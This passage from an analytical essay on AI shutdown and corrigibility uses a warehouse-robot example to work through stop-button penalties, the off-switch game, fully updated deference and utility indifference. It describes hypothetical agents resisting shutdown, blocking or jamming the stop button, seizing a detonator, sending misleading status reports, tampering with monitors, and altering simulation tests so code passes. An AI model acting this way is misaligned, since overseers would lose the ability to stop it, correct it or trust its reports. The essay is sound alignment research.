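A fixed credit also goes out of date when the stake changes. With a credit of $r = 9$ and a stake of 10, the robot leaves the button alone. If the operator adds a second crate, the stake rises to 20 and the safe band moves to between 17.5 and 20.625. A credit of 9 is now too low, so the robot blocks the aisle. Armstrong's utility indifference avoids this by recalculating the credit as the agent's prospects change.

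### Penalizing the blocking itself

Designers could also leave out the credit and penalize blocking the aisle. Placing the pallet would then lower the planner's score by 0.5 for effort plus the penalty, so any penalty above 1.5 would make it worse than leaving the button alone. For a job worth 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 199.5. A hard constraint against pallets in that aisle would work however much the job was worth.

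This patch works for the pallet, as LeCun's remark about simple terms suggests it would. But the robot could also jam the button, take a route out of the supervisor's sight, do the risky part of the job during the lunch break, or send a reassuring status report. The planner chooses the lowest-cost plan it finds, so each patch only moves it to the method with the next lowest cost. If leaving the button alone has a cost of 2, designers have to cover every method that reliably prevents the press at a cost below 2. For a job worth 1,000, they have to cover every such method with a cost below 200, presumably a much longer list.

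A planner could also target the person who can shut it down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone in a room with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the human. Armstrong expected this to add only slight difficulty for an extremely intelligent machine.

Omohundro had described the same problem in his 2008 talk, though he was discussing how to keep machines from improving themselves. He said a machine will treat barriers around its code as "problems to solve". If designers give it a revulsion to changing its code, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software and change that instead. He thought it hopeless to try to block every such workaround. A warehouse robot penalized for moving pallets into the aisle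 could similarly use a forklift to move them there.

Soares and colleagues considered adding penalties for deception, for blocking access to the shutdown button and for building new agents without buttons, but they thought the approach generally unsatisfactory. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. An agent penalized for deception still has its original reason to mislead the programmers, so it will search for "exotic ways" to influence them that don't match the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues also think it is a mistake to run a search that would harm people if it succeeded, even if everyone expects it to fail.

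The objection to the search itself seems too strong for planners. A robot that plans a path around a person may well consider paths through the person and reject them, and few people would call this a design error. The collision penalty is trustworthy because it measures the harm directly, as the distance to a human body, whereas a penalty for pallets in an aisle covers only one way of causing harm.

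This suggests penalizing the effect. Suppose we subtract from the robot's score 10 times any reduction it causes in the probability of an effective stop request. Blocking the button by any method then lowers the score by $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ plus the effort involved, which is always more than the 2 lost by leaving the button alone. In the example, this penalty covers the jammed button, the lunch break and the forklift without anyone having to list them.

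But the designers now depend on the robot's own forecast of what the supervisor will do. The baseline of 0.2 is the probability of a stop if the robot leaves the button alone, and in a real warehouse someone has to define what leaving it alone means. The penalty also applies to careful driving. If careful driving lowers the probability of a stop from 0.2 to 0.1, the robot's expected task loss falls by 1 and its penalty rises by 1. Avoiding stops then no longer gives the robot a reason to drive carefully, so another guardrail would have to provide one.

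### Whether a clever machine would know better

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a forum post about Russell's coffee robot, tries to strengthen LeCun's side. It distinguishes a machine built only to carry coffee, which is dangerous in the way industrial machinery is, from a general servant that can follow any request. The servant has to work out whose coffee to bring, how much, and that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills. The post asks why a machine that gets all this right would go wrong only on whether it may kill someone on the way, and suggests that general intelligence may bring some safeguards with it.

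This argument is good for machines whose objective is to do what people mean, but it doesn't help much if the objective is a fixed cost that leaves something out. The warehouse robot's world model may predict perfectly that the supervisor will object to the pallet. That prediction affects the robot's choice only through the cost function, which gives the objection no weight unless the designers included a term for it. Soares and colleagues similarly argue that an agent can know its programmers intended a different goal and still have no reason to pursue it.

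### How many patches would be needed

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyze the problem of endless patches mathematically, for objectives that score only outcomes. The paper describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent's objective counts outages and requires the code to pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep the code passing. Designers can rule out any one such failure once they identify it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

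Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designers' true preferences $r^*$ that a safe objective $\hat r$ must contain:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)} \; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The second factor measures how far the safety threshold $V^\dagger$ lies above the results of optimizing an arbitrary objective, which have average $\bar V$ and spread $\bar\sigma$. It is large when good outcomes are rare. The first factor is large when even a capable agent can rarely bring about any particular outcome $o$, so the objective has to rank many alternatives correctly. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one good outcome might take terabytes and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them.

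The bound is not always so high. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary objective's figure is 0.01, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, so that the bound depends on the chance of reaching a group. If all the outcomes in which the machine promptly switches itself off formed such a group, a capable machine could almost always reach it, and the first factor would fall to about 1.

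The theorem is therefore better evidence that designers can't complete an objective by patching it than that they can't write a good shutdown term.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an imperfect objective can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. This fits the warehouse example, where a planner that can't find a method costing less than 2 leaves the button alone. Limiting a planner's search is a safeguard, but it takes away some of the ability that makes planners attractive.

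### Hunger, pain and curiosity

LeCun's agent would have costs besides its task and its guardrails. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that several of the intrinsic costs LeCun suggests would work against human control.

Suppose the cost rises as the battery runs down, and the agent predicts people might not recharge it. Plans that secure a power supply then score better. The agent might flatter people into recharging it, but a plan that lets it recharge without anyone's permission would score even higher. Similarly, a cost for pain favors plans that keep people from damaging the agent, and a reward for novelty favors plans that let it explore without asking.

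Byrnes doubts that removing these three terms would solve the problem, because he thinks curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same problem. He also doubts that treating the agent well would be enough, as it is with human employees, who feel hunger and pain too. He argues that most employees are also kind and respect norms, whereas sociopaths feel hunger and pain but don't become kind when people treat them well.

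How these terms affect shutdown depends on how the cost function scores a robot that is off. If the pain and hunger terms are zero when the power is off, shutdown ends the discomfort, so a robot that predicts a long stretch of discomfort has an incentive to provoke shutdown. If a flat battery still counts as a cost while the robot is off, the robot has an incentive to prevent shutdown. LeCun's paper doesn't describe the cost module in enough detail to settle this, and that lack of detail is Byrnes's main complaint.

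Byrnes also guesses how designers might build LeCun's social terms, such as the cost for human pain. People would label video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, a neural network would learn to predict the labels, and designers would freeze the network and put it in the cost module. An agent could score extremely well by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they praise it in their delirium. It might also discover that films with certain odd textures score even higher. That could be harmless until the agent predicts that people will want to switch off its films, which would give it a reason to stop them.

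Freezing the network prevents drift, as LeCun wanted, but also keeps it from correcting its errors, which the planner's search tends to find. Byrnes adds that the critic, which estimates costs further ahead, has the same weakness in situations unlike its past experience. He considers the cost module an open technical problem and thinks other work on the program should stop until somebody solves it, but he doesn't claim that the architecture must be unsafe.

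One reply to Byrnes is that conflicting motives may be useful. People also have conflicting selfish and social motives, and a perfectly subservient robot could be dangerous if the wrong person controlled it. Designers could add a monitor that records how much each kind of cost usually contributes to a decision. If self-interested costs had an unusually large influence on a plan, the monitor would make the agent stop and plan again.

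The monitor might detect a robot that takes risks with people to save its battery. It would have more trouble detecting the plan to block the aisle with the pallet, because the robot chooses that plan for its lower task cost, which is also why it chooses nearly every harmless plan. The monitor would have to detect that the task cost is lower because nobody can interrupt the job. The monitor could also fail, and the robot could tamper with it, so it needs the same protection as the stop button.

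### How far the argument generalizes

A claim that machines will resist shutdown is incomplete without a description of the environment, meaning the available actions and their outcomes, and of the objectives the machine is likely to have. Russell's coffee robot is certain to disable the human in the environment he described. The warehouse robot blocks the aisle when the probability of a press is 0.2, but not when it is 0.02. Much of the 2019 debate was about whether machines seek power in general. It would have been more useful to ask how likely seeking power is to be the best plan in a given environment.

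In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow takes up that question for a superintelligent agent whose goals people know nothing about. Gallow first separates what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes too much time and will probably fail. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. The same reasoning explains why the warehouse robot ignores the button when blocking it takes more effort than it saves.

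Gallow then treats the agent's goals as a random draw from all possible goals. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so it has no general bias toward self-preservation. It does have some weaker biases. If its values are normally distributed, it is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. It also tends to choose options that allow more choices later, though this isn't the same as staying alive. For example, an agent with random goals will often play repeated rounds of Russian roulette rather than take a safe exit that ends the game, because playing can lead to more choices.

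To apply this method to the warehouse, suppose that a press always stops the robot, and that the robot's goals are random with normally distributed values. Leaving the button alone has two possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while blocking and provoking each have one certain outcome. Leaving the button alone is then the best option for about 32% of possible goals, and blocking and provoking for about 34% each. Rationality alone therefore gives the robot hardly any bias toward interference, and no more toward preventing a stop than toward provoking one.

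But designers choose a robot's goals rather than drawing them at random. They pick a cost that is low when the job is done, and a robot can't do most jobs while it is off. This choice produces the comparison of 2 with 0.5, so Gallow's result leaves the warehouse argument intact and weakens only the broader claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine will protect itself, whatever its goals.

Gallow also notes that much of the formal work assumes that an agent doesn't care how an outcome comes about. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, makes this assumption in seeking to formalize Omohundro's mainly philosophical arguments. The assumption may be unrealistic for an unknown superintelligence, but it holds for a planner whose cost is the distance between the final state and a goal image. Such a planner is indifferent between delivering a crate past an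 open button and delivering it past a blocked one. LeCun's guardrails, which score every state along the way, are meant to remove this indifference.

Gallow does find a bias toward keeping one's present goals, and concludes that the agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change those goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the dangerous conclusions. This difficulty largely disappears for a planner with an explicit cost function, because an action promotes the planner's objective if it lowers the predicted cost.

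## The case for making the agent uncertain about its objective

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell expects a machine to protect its off switch "given more or less any definite objective" (quoted in Conitzer, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, 2026). His remedy is to make the machine unsure of its objective. He proposes three principles, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates: the robot's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them.

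A robot that is uncertain about its objective can learn something about it from a stop request. Researchers study this idea with assistance games, in which a person and a robot share one payoff but only the person knows how the payoff depends on the outcome. An older name for these games is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$, on a scale where a robot that is off has a value of 0. The human knows $U$. The robot has only a probability distribution over $U$, but both aim for the outcome that is most valuable to the human.

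The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

| Robot's move | Human allows the action | Human switches the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Defer | $U$ | 0 |
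| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so deferring always yields the larger of $U$ and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing such a human never does worse by deferring:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

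Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut across a walkway, and it assigns probability 0.6 to $U = +10$ and 0.4 to $U = -10$. Acting has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot defers, the supervisor allows the good shortcut and stops the bad one, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. Blocking the stop button would therefore lower this robot's expected value from 6 to 2, whereas the robot with a fixed objective gained by blocking it.

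Deferring can be better than acting even if the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes. If they make the wrong choice 10% of the time, deferring is worth $0.9 \times 6 - 0.1 \times 4 = 5$. The error rate would have to reach 40% before acting was as good as deferring.

### The same game with a fixed objective

Now suppose the robot is certain that $U$ is 2, the average value of the shortcut in the first example. Acting looks exactly as good as before, but the robot no longer expects to learn anything about $U$ from the supervisor.

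| Robot's belief | Act | Switch off | Defer, no human error | Defer, 10% human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ is +10 or −10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| $U$ is certainly 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by deferring to a perfect supervisor. If the supervisor has a 10% chance of making a mistake, the robot prefers to act, because deferring would only add that risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that deferring is optimal for such a robot only if the human is rational.

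Giving a planner several candidate cost functions and letting it minimize their average doesn't by itself provide the benefit of uncertainty. The average of +10 and −10, weighted by their probabilities, is 2, so the planner does whatever the certain robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it had the average reward function.

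The planner must also expect the supervisor's choice to depend on which candidate is right. The robot could have the full distribution over $U$ but model the supervisor as a random event that stops it 40% of the time, whatever the shortcut is worth. Deferring would then be worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, less than acting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a similar condition, that an agent has reason to avoid a human veto when it treats its goal as settled and models intervention as outside interference rather than correction.

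### Plans that wait for an answer

A planner can represent all of this correctly and still have no reason to ask. LeCun's planning formula chooses one list of actions, $a_0$ to $a_{T-1}$, in advance. The list can be "ask, then go" or "ask, then stop", but it can't be "ask, then go if the answer is yes". If the robot has to carry out the answer itself, the first list is worth 2 and the second 0, less any delay. Only the conditional plan is worth 6, and the search doesn't include it. In symbols, the planner computes the right side of this inequality when it needs the left:

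$$\sum_{E} p(E)\, \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here $E$ ranges over the possible answers, $p(E)$ is the probability of each, and $U(a)$ is the value of option $a$. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information.

Replanning doesn't solve the problem. If the supervisor shouts "no", the planner can take that into account in the next cycle and stop the robot. But it won't have counted this benefit in any earlier cycle, so it has no reason to wait for an answer or to keep the supervisor within earshot.

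A button that cuts the power is an exception, because it stops the planner without the planner having to respond. If the supervisor presses it, the unconditional list "announce the shortcut, wait, then go" is cut short, so a planner whose model links presses to bad shortcuts would correctly value the list at 6.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) treats a proposal to the human as a plan with a branch for each response. A planner could search over such plans, but each yes-or-no question doubles the number of branches. Ten questions in a row give 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and the planner needs a suitable action for each.

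The inequality is a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Neth (2025) examines its assumptions in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* and illustrates it with Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking is then worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Rob still has a reason to ask, but a very small one.

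Good's theorem assumes that learning is free, that the agent maximizes expected utility, and that it is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth argues that real AI agents may fail the last two conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update wrongly will, in some situations, do better to refuse free information. How much this matters presumably depends on how far apart the values of the options are. A small chance of faulty updating wouldn't change the warehouse robot's choice between 5 and 2, but it could easily change Rob's choice between 40.5 and 40.

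Designers may also have good reasons to build agents that don't maximize expected utility. Neth gives the example of an agent that puts extra weight on bad outcomes and so sometimes avoids information that might mislead it. The worst-case planning in LeCun's 2024 slides is an extreme version. If the supervisor can make mistakes, the worst result of deferring is an approved bad shortcut, which has a value of −10 and is no better than the worst result of acting. Switching off guarantees 0, so the worst-case planner would switch itself off without asking. This is safe, but it makes the planner of little use in a warehouse.

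### Supervisors who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler isn't competent to correct it.

To study cases in between, they model a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Suppose also that the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring over the next best move is then

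$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, \Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term makes up for this loss when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices follow $U$ closely.

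Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, thought these assumptions unnatural and allowed any belief about $U$ and any pattern of error. They represent a human who errs as one who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what is good for them. This makes the game one between two rational players. The robot should act without asking only if

$$p^+\, \epsilon^+\, e^+ \;>\; p^-\, (1-\epsilon^-)\, |e^-|$$

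Here $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the action is good or bad, $e^+$ and $e^-$ are its average values in those cases, and $\epsilon^+$ and $\epsilon^-$ are the human's error rates. The left side is the value the human destroys by stopping good actions, and the right side is the harm they prevent by stopping bad ones.

The method needs a supervisor who stops bad shortcuts, even if they also stop some good ones. A nervous supervisor who stops every bad shortcut can also stop up to two thirds of the good ones before the robot does better by acting without asking. A supervisor who approves everything never gets in the robot's way, but gives it no reason to ask.

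Conitzer worries about something like the second supervisor. For this approach to work well, people must be able to judge whether an AI system should be shut down, and they must then act on that judgment. They may be tempted to leave a dangerous system running because it is so useful.

Neth adds that the robot may misunderstand a human who has judged correctly. Suppose Rob sometimes mishears Alice's "yes" as "no" or her "no" as "yes". In the second hotel example, where asking gains only 0.5, Rob does better by booking without asking if it mishears more than about 1.2% of her answers.

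Defenders can reply that a robot should sometimes overrule people. Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell found that a robot that infers a fallible person's preferences can serve that person better than one that obeys every instruction, as *The Veto Variable* recounts. This is a good argument in the case of the car with the toddler, but it is less reassuring about shutdown, because the robot decides whom to overrule, and a robot that underestimates its supervisor will overrule them when they are right.

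Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot serves people best when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one with too little confidence can't tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Thorstad is more optimistic about what happens once somebody asks an agent to shut down. He argues that the request is credible evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the consequences should become much more willing to stop. The warehouse example supports this. If a supervisor with a 10% error rate says "stop", the probability that the shortcut is harmful rises from 0.4 to 0.86, and the shortcut's expected value falls from 2 to about −7. The robot then has good reason to stop, even though it knows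 the supervisor is sometimes wrong.

Thorstad thinks anyone who expects resistance has to explain why, after an emphatic request, an agent would be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. A planner with a fixed objective may be unconcerned because its cost function has no term for those preferences.

### More than one round

The original game has a single round, so a robot loses no future reward by shutting down. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that the first action is bad, but the second might still be good. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next round.

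Freedman and Gleave repair this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut off". If the human shuts the robot off when they could have asked it to wait, the robot can infer that its other action is no good either. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead obtains guarantees over many steps by ranking deference above the task.

They also consider the downside of asking. In the shortcut example, the robot would stop asking if each question lowered the payoff by more than 4, or by more than 3 with a supervisor who errs 10% of the time. A household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be too annoying to use, so a sensible one will often act without asking. Freedman and Gleave think this may be tolerable, because the robot would still shut down if told to. When their robots do disobey, they usually pause or gather information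 and are unlikely to go ahead with the rejected plan.

### What the robot knows and the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational.

In their main example, an AI assistant has obtained some code to delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0:

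| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. The person can't tell which kind of code the assistant has, so their best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Their average payoff is then $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

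The assistant thus bypasses its off switch even though it shares the person's goals and the person makes no errors. Part of the advantage is that the assistant asks only about modern code, so when it asks, the person knows what they are approving.

Some obvious remedies, such as giving the person more information, can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking. Garber and colleagues found that letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it ask less often. If it can report everything it has observed, however, at least one optimal strategy is to always defer.

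Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding the switch to maximize a payoff function could be harmful, because the function may not capture everything people care about. This is their answer to the possible objection that there is nothing to fix if the assistant skips the question only when this benefits the person. They leave open whether examples like theirs are common in practice. For the warehouse, their result is a reason to prefer a robot that can tell the supervisor all the relevant facts before proposing a shortcut. A robot with many sensors may not have time to do this.

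### Errors in the robot's model

The theorem also assumes that the true objective is among those the robot considers possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single wrong sign could violate this assumption. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The unknown $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus.

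The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50, which reduces the expected value of the game by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever they do.

Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey. If designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the game is worth playing again, with an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the command doesn't work, the faulty version takes that route. The blocked aisle problem can therefore also occur in a robot that is uncertain about its objective.

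Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. It should be a small module that engineers can verify separately, and the robot should have no incentive to remove or avoid it. Carey thinks an assistance game could probably describe such a robot, so Carey's objection is to relying on uncertainty alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to optimize a human's utility, and that building one is an open problem.

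### Fully updated deference

Even a robot without programming errors may stop deferring to the human once it has learned enough about $U$, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper. In their game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's choice. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

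Suppose the warehouse robot could learn the shortcut's value by studying the supervisor's past decisions. It would then take the shortcut only when it was good, for a value of 6. Deferring to a supervisor who errs 10% of the time is worth only 5, so the robot would put in effort worth up to 1 to keep the supervisor from stopping it first.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops this into a general objection. In its example, an AI considers three utility functions possible and begins to optimize one of them. It sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and infers that it chose the wrong function. It could now guess between the other two, or let the programmers shut it down and pursue the right one themselves. If no outcome is good under both remaining functions, shutdown may well be better than guessing.

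But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, learn which function is right by watching people, and then optimize that one. If it is better at optimizing than people are, this gives a better result than leaving the optimizing to them. An AI that can foresee this has reason to resist shutdown from the start.

Making the objective harder to learn doesn't ensure that the AI keeps deferring to humans. The AI defers only because human behavior reflects the true utility function, which also lets the AI learn that function by observation. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and behaves like an agent with a fixed objective.

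Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. The post gives the example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI asks what the color is, and once people answer "red", it no longer needs them.

Russell replied that such an AI would have to be completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except paperclips in various colors. An AI that starts with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that observing is itself an action, which the AI would propose to people first unless it was sure they would allow it. Even if the AI ended up with a slightly wrong objective, people who still got 99.9%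 of the achievable benefit would probably be far better off than without the AI.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He believes any learning rule people now know how to write down would, even after the AI had gathered all that evidence, settle on an average far from human values. Nobody would need to stop an AI with a perfect rule, but an AI with an imperfect one would not let anyone correct the rule.

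Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's figure of 99.9% settles this only if the remaining error is harmless. But the objection gives little indication of how soon deference would end. A robot with many human preferences still to learn could have reason to defer for years, and people could use that time to find its mistakes. In the hotel example, the incentive to defer falls from 8 to 0.5 as the robot's uncertainty shrinks, so it would be weakest in a robot that has become confident in its own model.

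Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone knows how to give this kind of uncertainty to a system trained by deep learning. Russell answered that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods, and that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already use conventional search. This reply works particularly well for LeCun's planners because they have an explicit cost function. Designers could replace it with a probability distribution over cost functions, add a model of how people's behavior depends on the true cost function, and search over conditional plans.

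Until recently, assistance games were too hard to solve on a large scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits AssistanceZero with the first scalable method. It learned to help people in the building game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In a game, designers can ensure that the true goal is one of the possibilities. Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether designers could do the same for human preferences in general.

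## Utility indifference, or compensating the agent for being shut down

Utility indifference gives an agent credit for stopping. The agent recalculates this credit itself, so that it always expects to do equally well whether or not somebody stops it.

Armstrong proposed the method in 2010 for the AI guarded by a person with a detonator. If an explosion had the same utility as a successful betrayal, the AI would gain nothing by seizing the detonator. But designers can't set the two equal without knowing how much the AI values betrayal, and if they knew that, they would remove the motive. Armstrong instead corrects the utility function so that the AI is indifferent to one chance event, which the designers wire to the explosives. They can add this correction without understanding the rest of the utility function.

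Other people had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button. Armstrong (2015) objects in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that this belief is hard to define in basic terms and that planting false beliefs in a superintelligent machine could have unpredictable results. Indifference changes what the AI values and leaves its beliefs accurate.

### The compensation formula

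Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a shutdown button. A normal utility $U_N$ scores the agent's job, and a shutdown utility $U_S$ scores its shutdown. If $a_1$ is the agent's first action, the one it takes before a possible press, its combined utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses} \end{cases}$$

where $f(a_1)$ is the compensation term. To find it, we require that after any first action the agent expects the same utility in both cases:

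$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] = \mathbb{E}[U_S + f(a_1) \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The agent has already taken $a_1$ by the time of the press, so $f(a_1)$ is a constant and we can move it out of the expectation:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had interrupted it, so it has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown, which removes the reason to provoke a press.

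After a press, the agent can no longer change $f(a_1)$, so its best second action is the one that maximizes $U_S$, and it shuts down. Before a press, both cases have the same expected value, so the value of a first action is just

$$\mathbb{E}[U;\, a_1] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$$

The probability of a press no longer appears as a weight. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent won't sacrifice anything, however small, just to change that probability.

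Suppose the warehouse robot's shutdown utility subtracts 10 for the unfinished job and a large penalty for carrying on after a request. If the robot leaves the button alone, the compensation is $0 - (-10) = 10$, so being stopped doesn't lower its total score. Blocking the aisle scores −0.5 because of the effort it takes. Swerving at the shelves also scores −0.5, as long as there is some small chance that the supervisor won't react. If the operator adds a second crate, the compensation automatically rises to 20.

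The shutdown utility is hard to write. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is halfway through constructing a building when somebody presses the button. Letting go of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent have to keep running for hours or days.

### The cost a planner would minimize

For a planner, utilities become costs. Let $C_S$ be the shutdown cost of a plan, $V_N(s)$ the lowest predicted ordinary cost from state $s$ if nobody interrupts, and $V_S(s)$ the lowest predicted shutdown cost from the same state. If a stop request arrives in state $s$, the planner scores the rest of its plan as

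$$C_S(\text{plan}) + V_N(s) - V_S(s)$$

The last two terms don't depend on the plan, so the planner picks the plan with the lowest shutdown cost. That cost equals $V_S(s)$, so it cancels and leaves $V_N(s)$, which is what carrying on would have cost. For the warehouse robot, the sum is $10 + 0 - 10 = 0$.

The planner can compute a guardrail for obeying stop requests from a single state, but computing the compensation requires a search. To get $V_N(s)$ for each state $s$ in which a press is possible, the planner has to find the best way to continue from $s$, even though it won't continue if the press comes.

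This second optimization takes a lot of computation. The two-room planner described earlier simulates 9,000 futures of five steps each for a single decision. If a press were possible at every step, and each step needed its own search of the same size, one decision would require $9{,}000 \times 5 \times 9{,}000$, or 405 million, simulated futures, not counting the searches for $V_S$.

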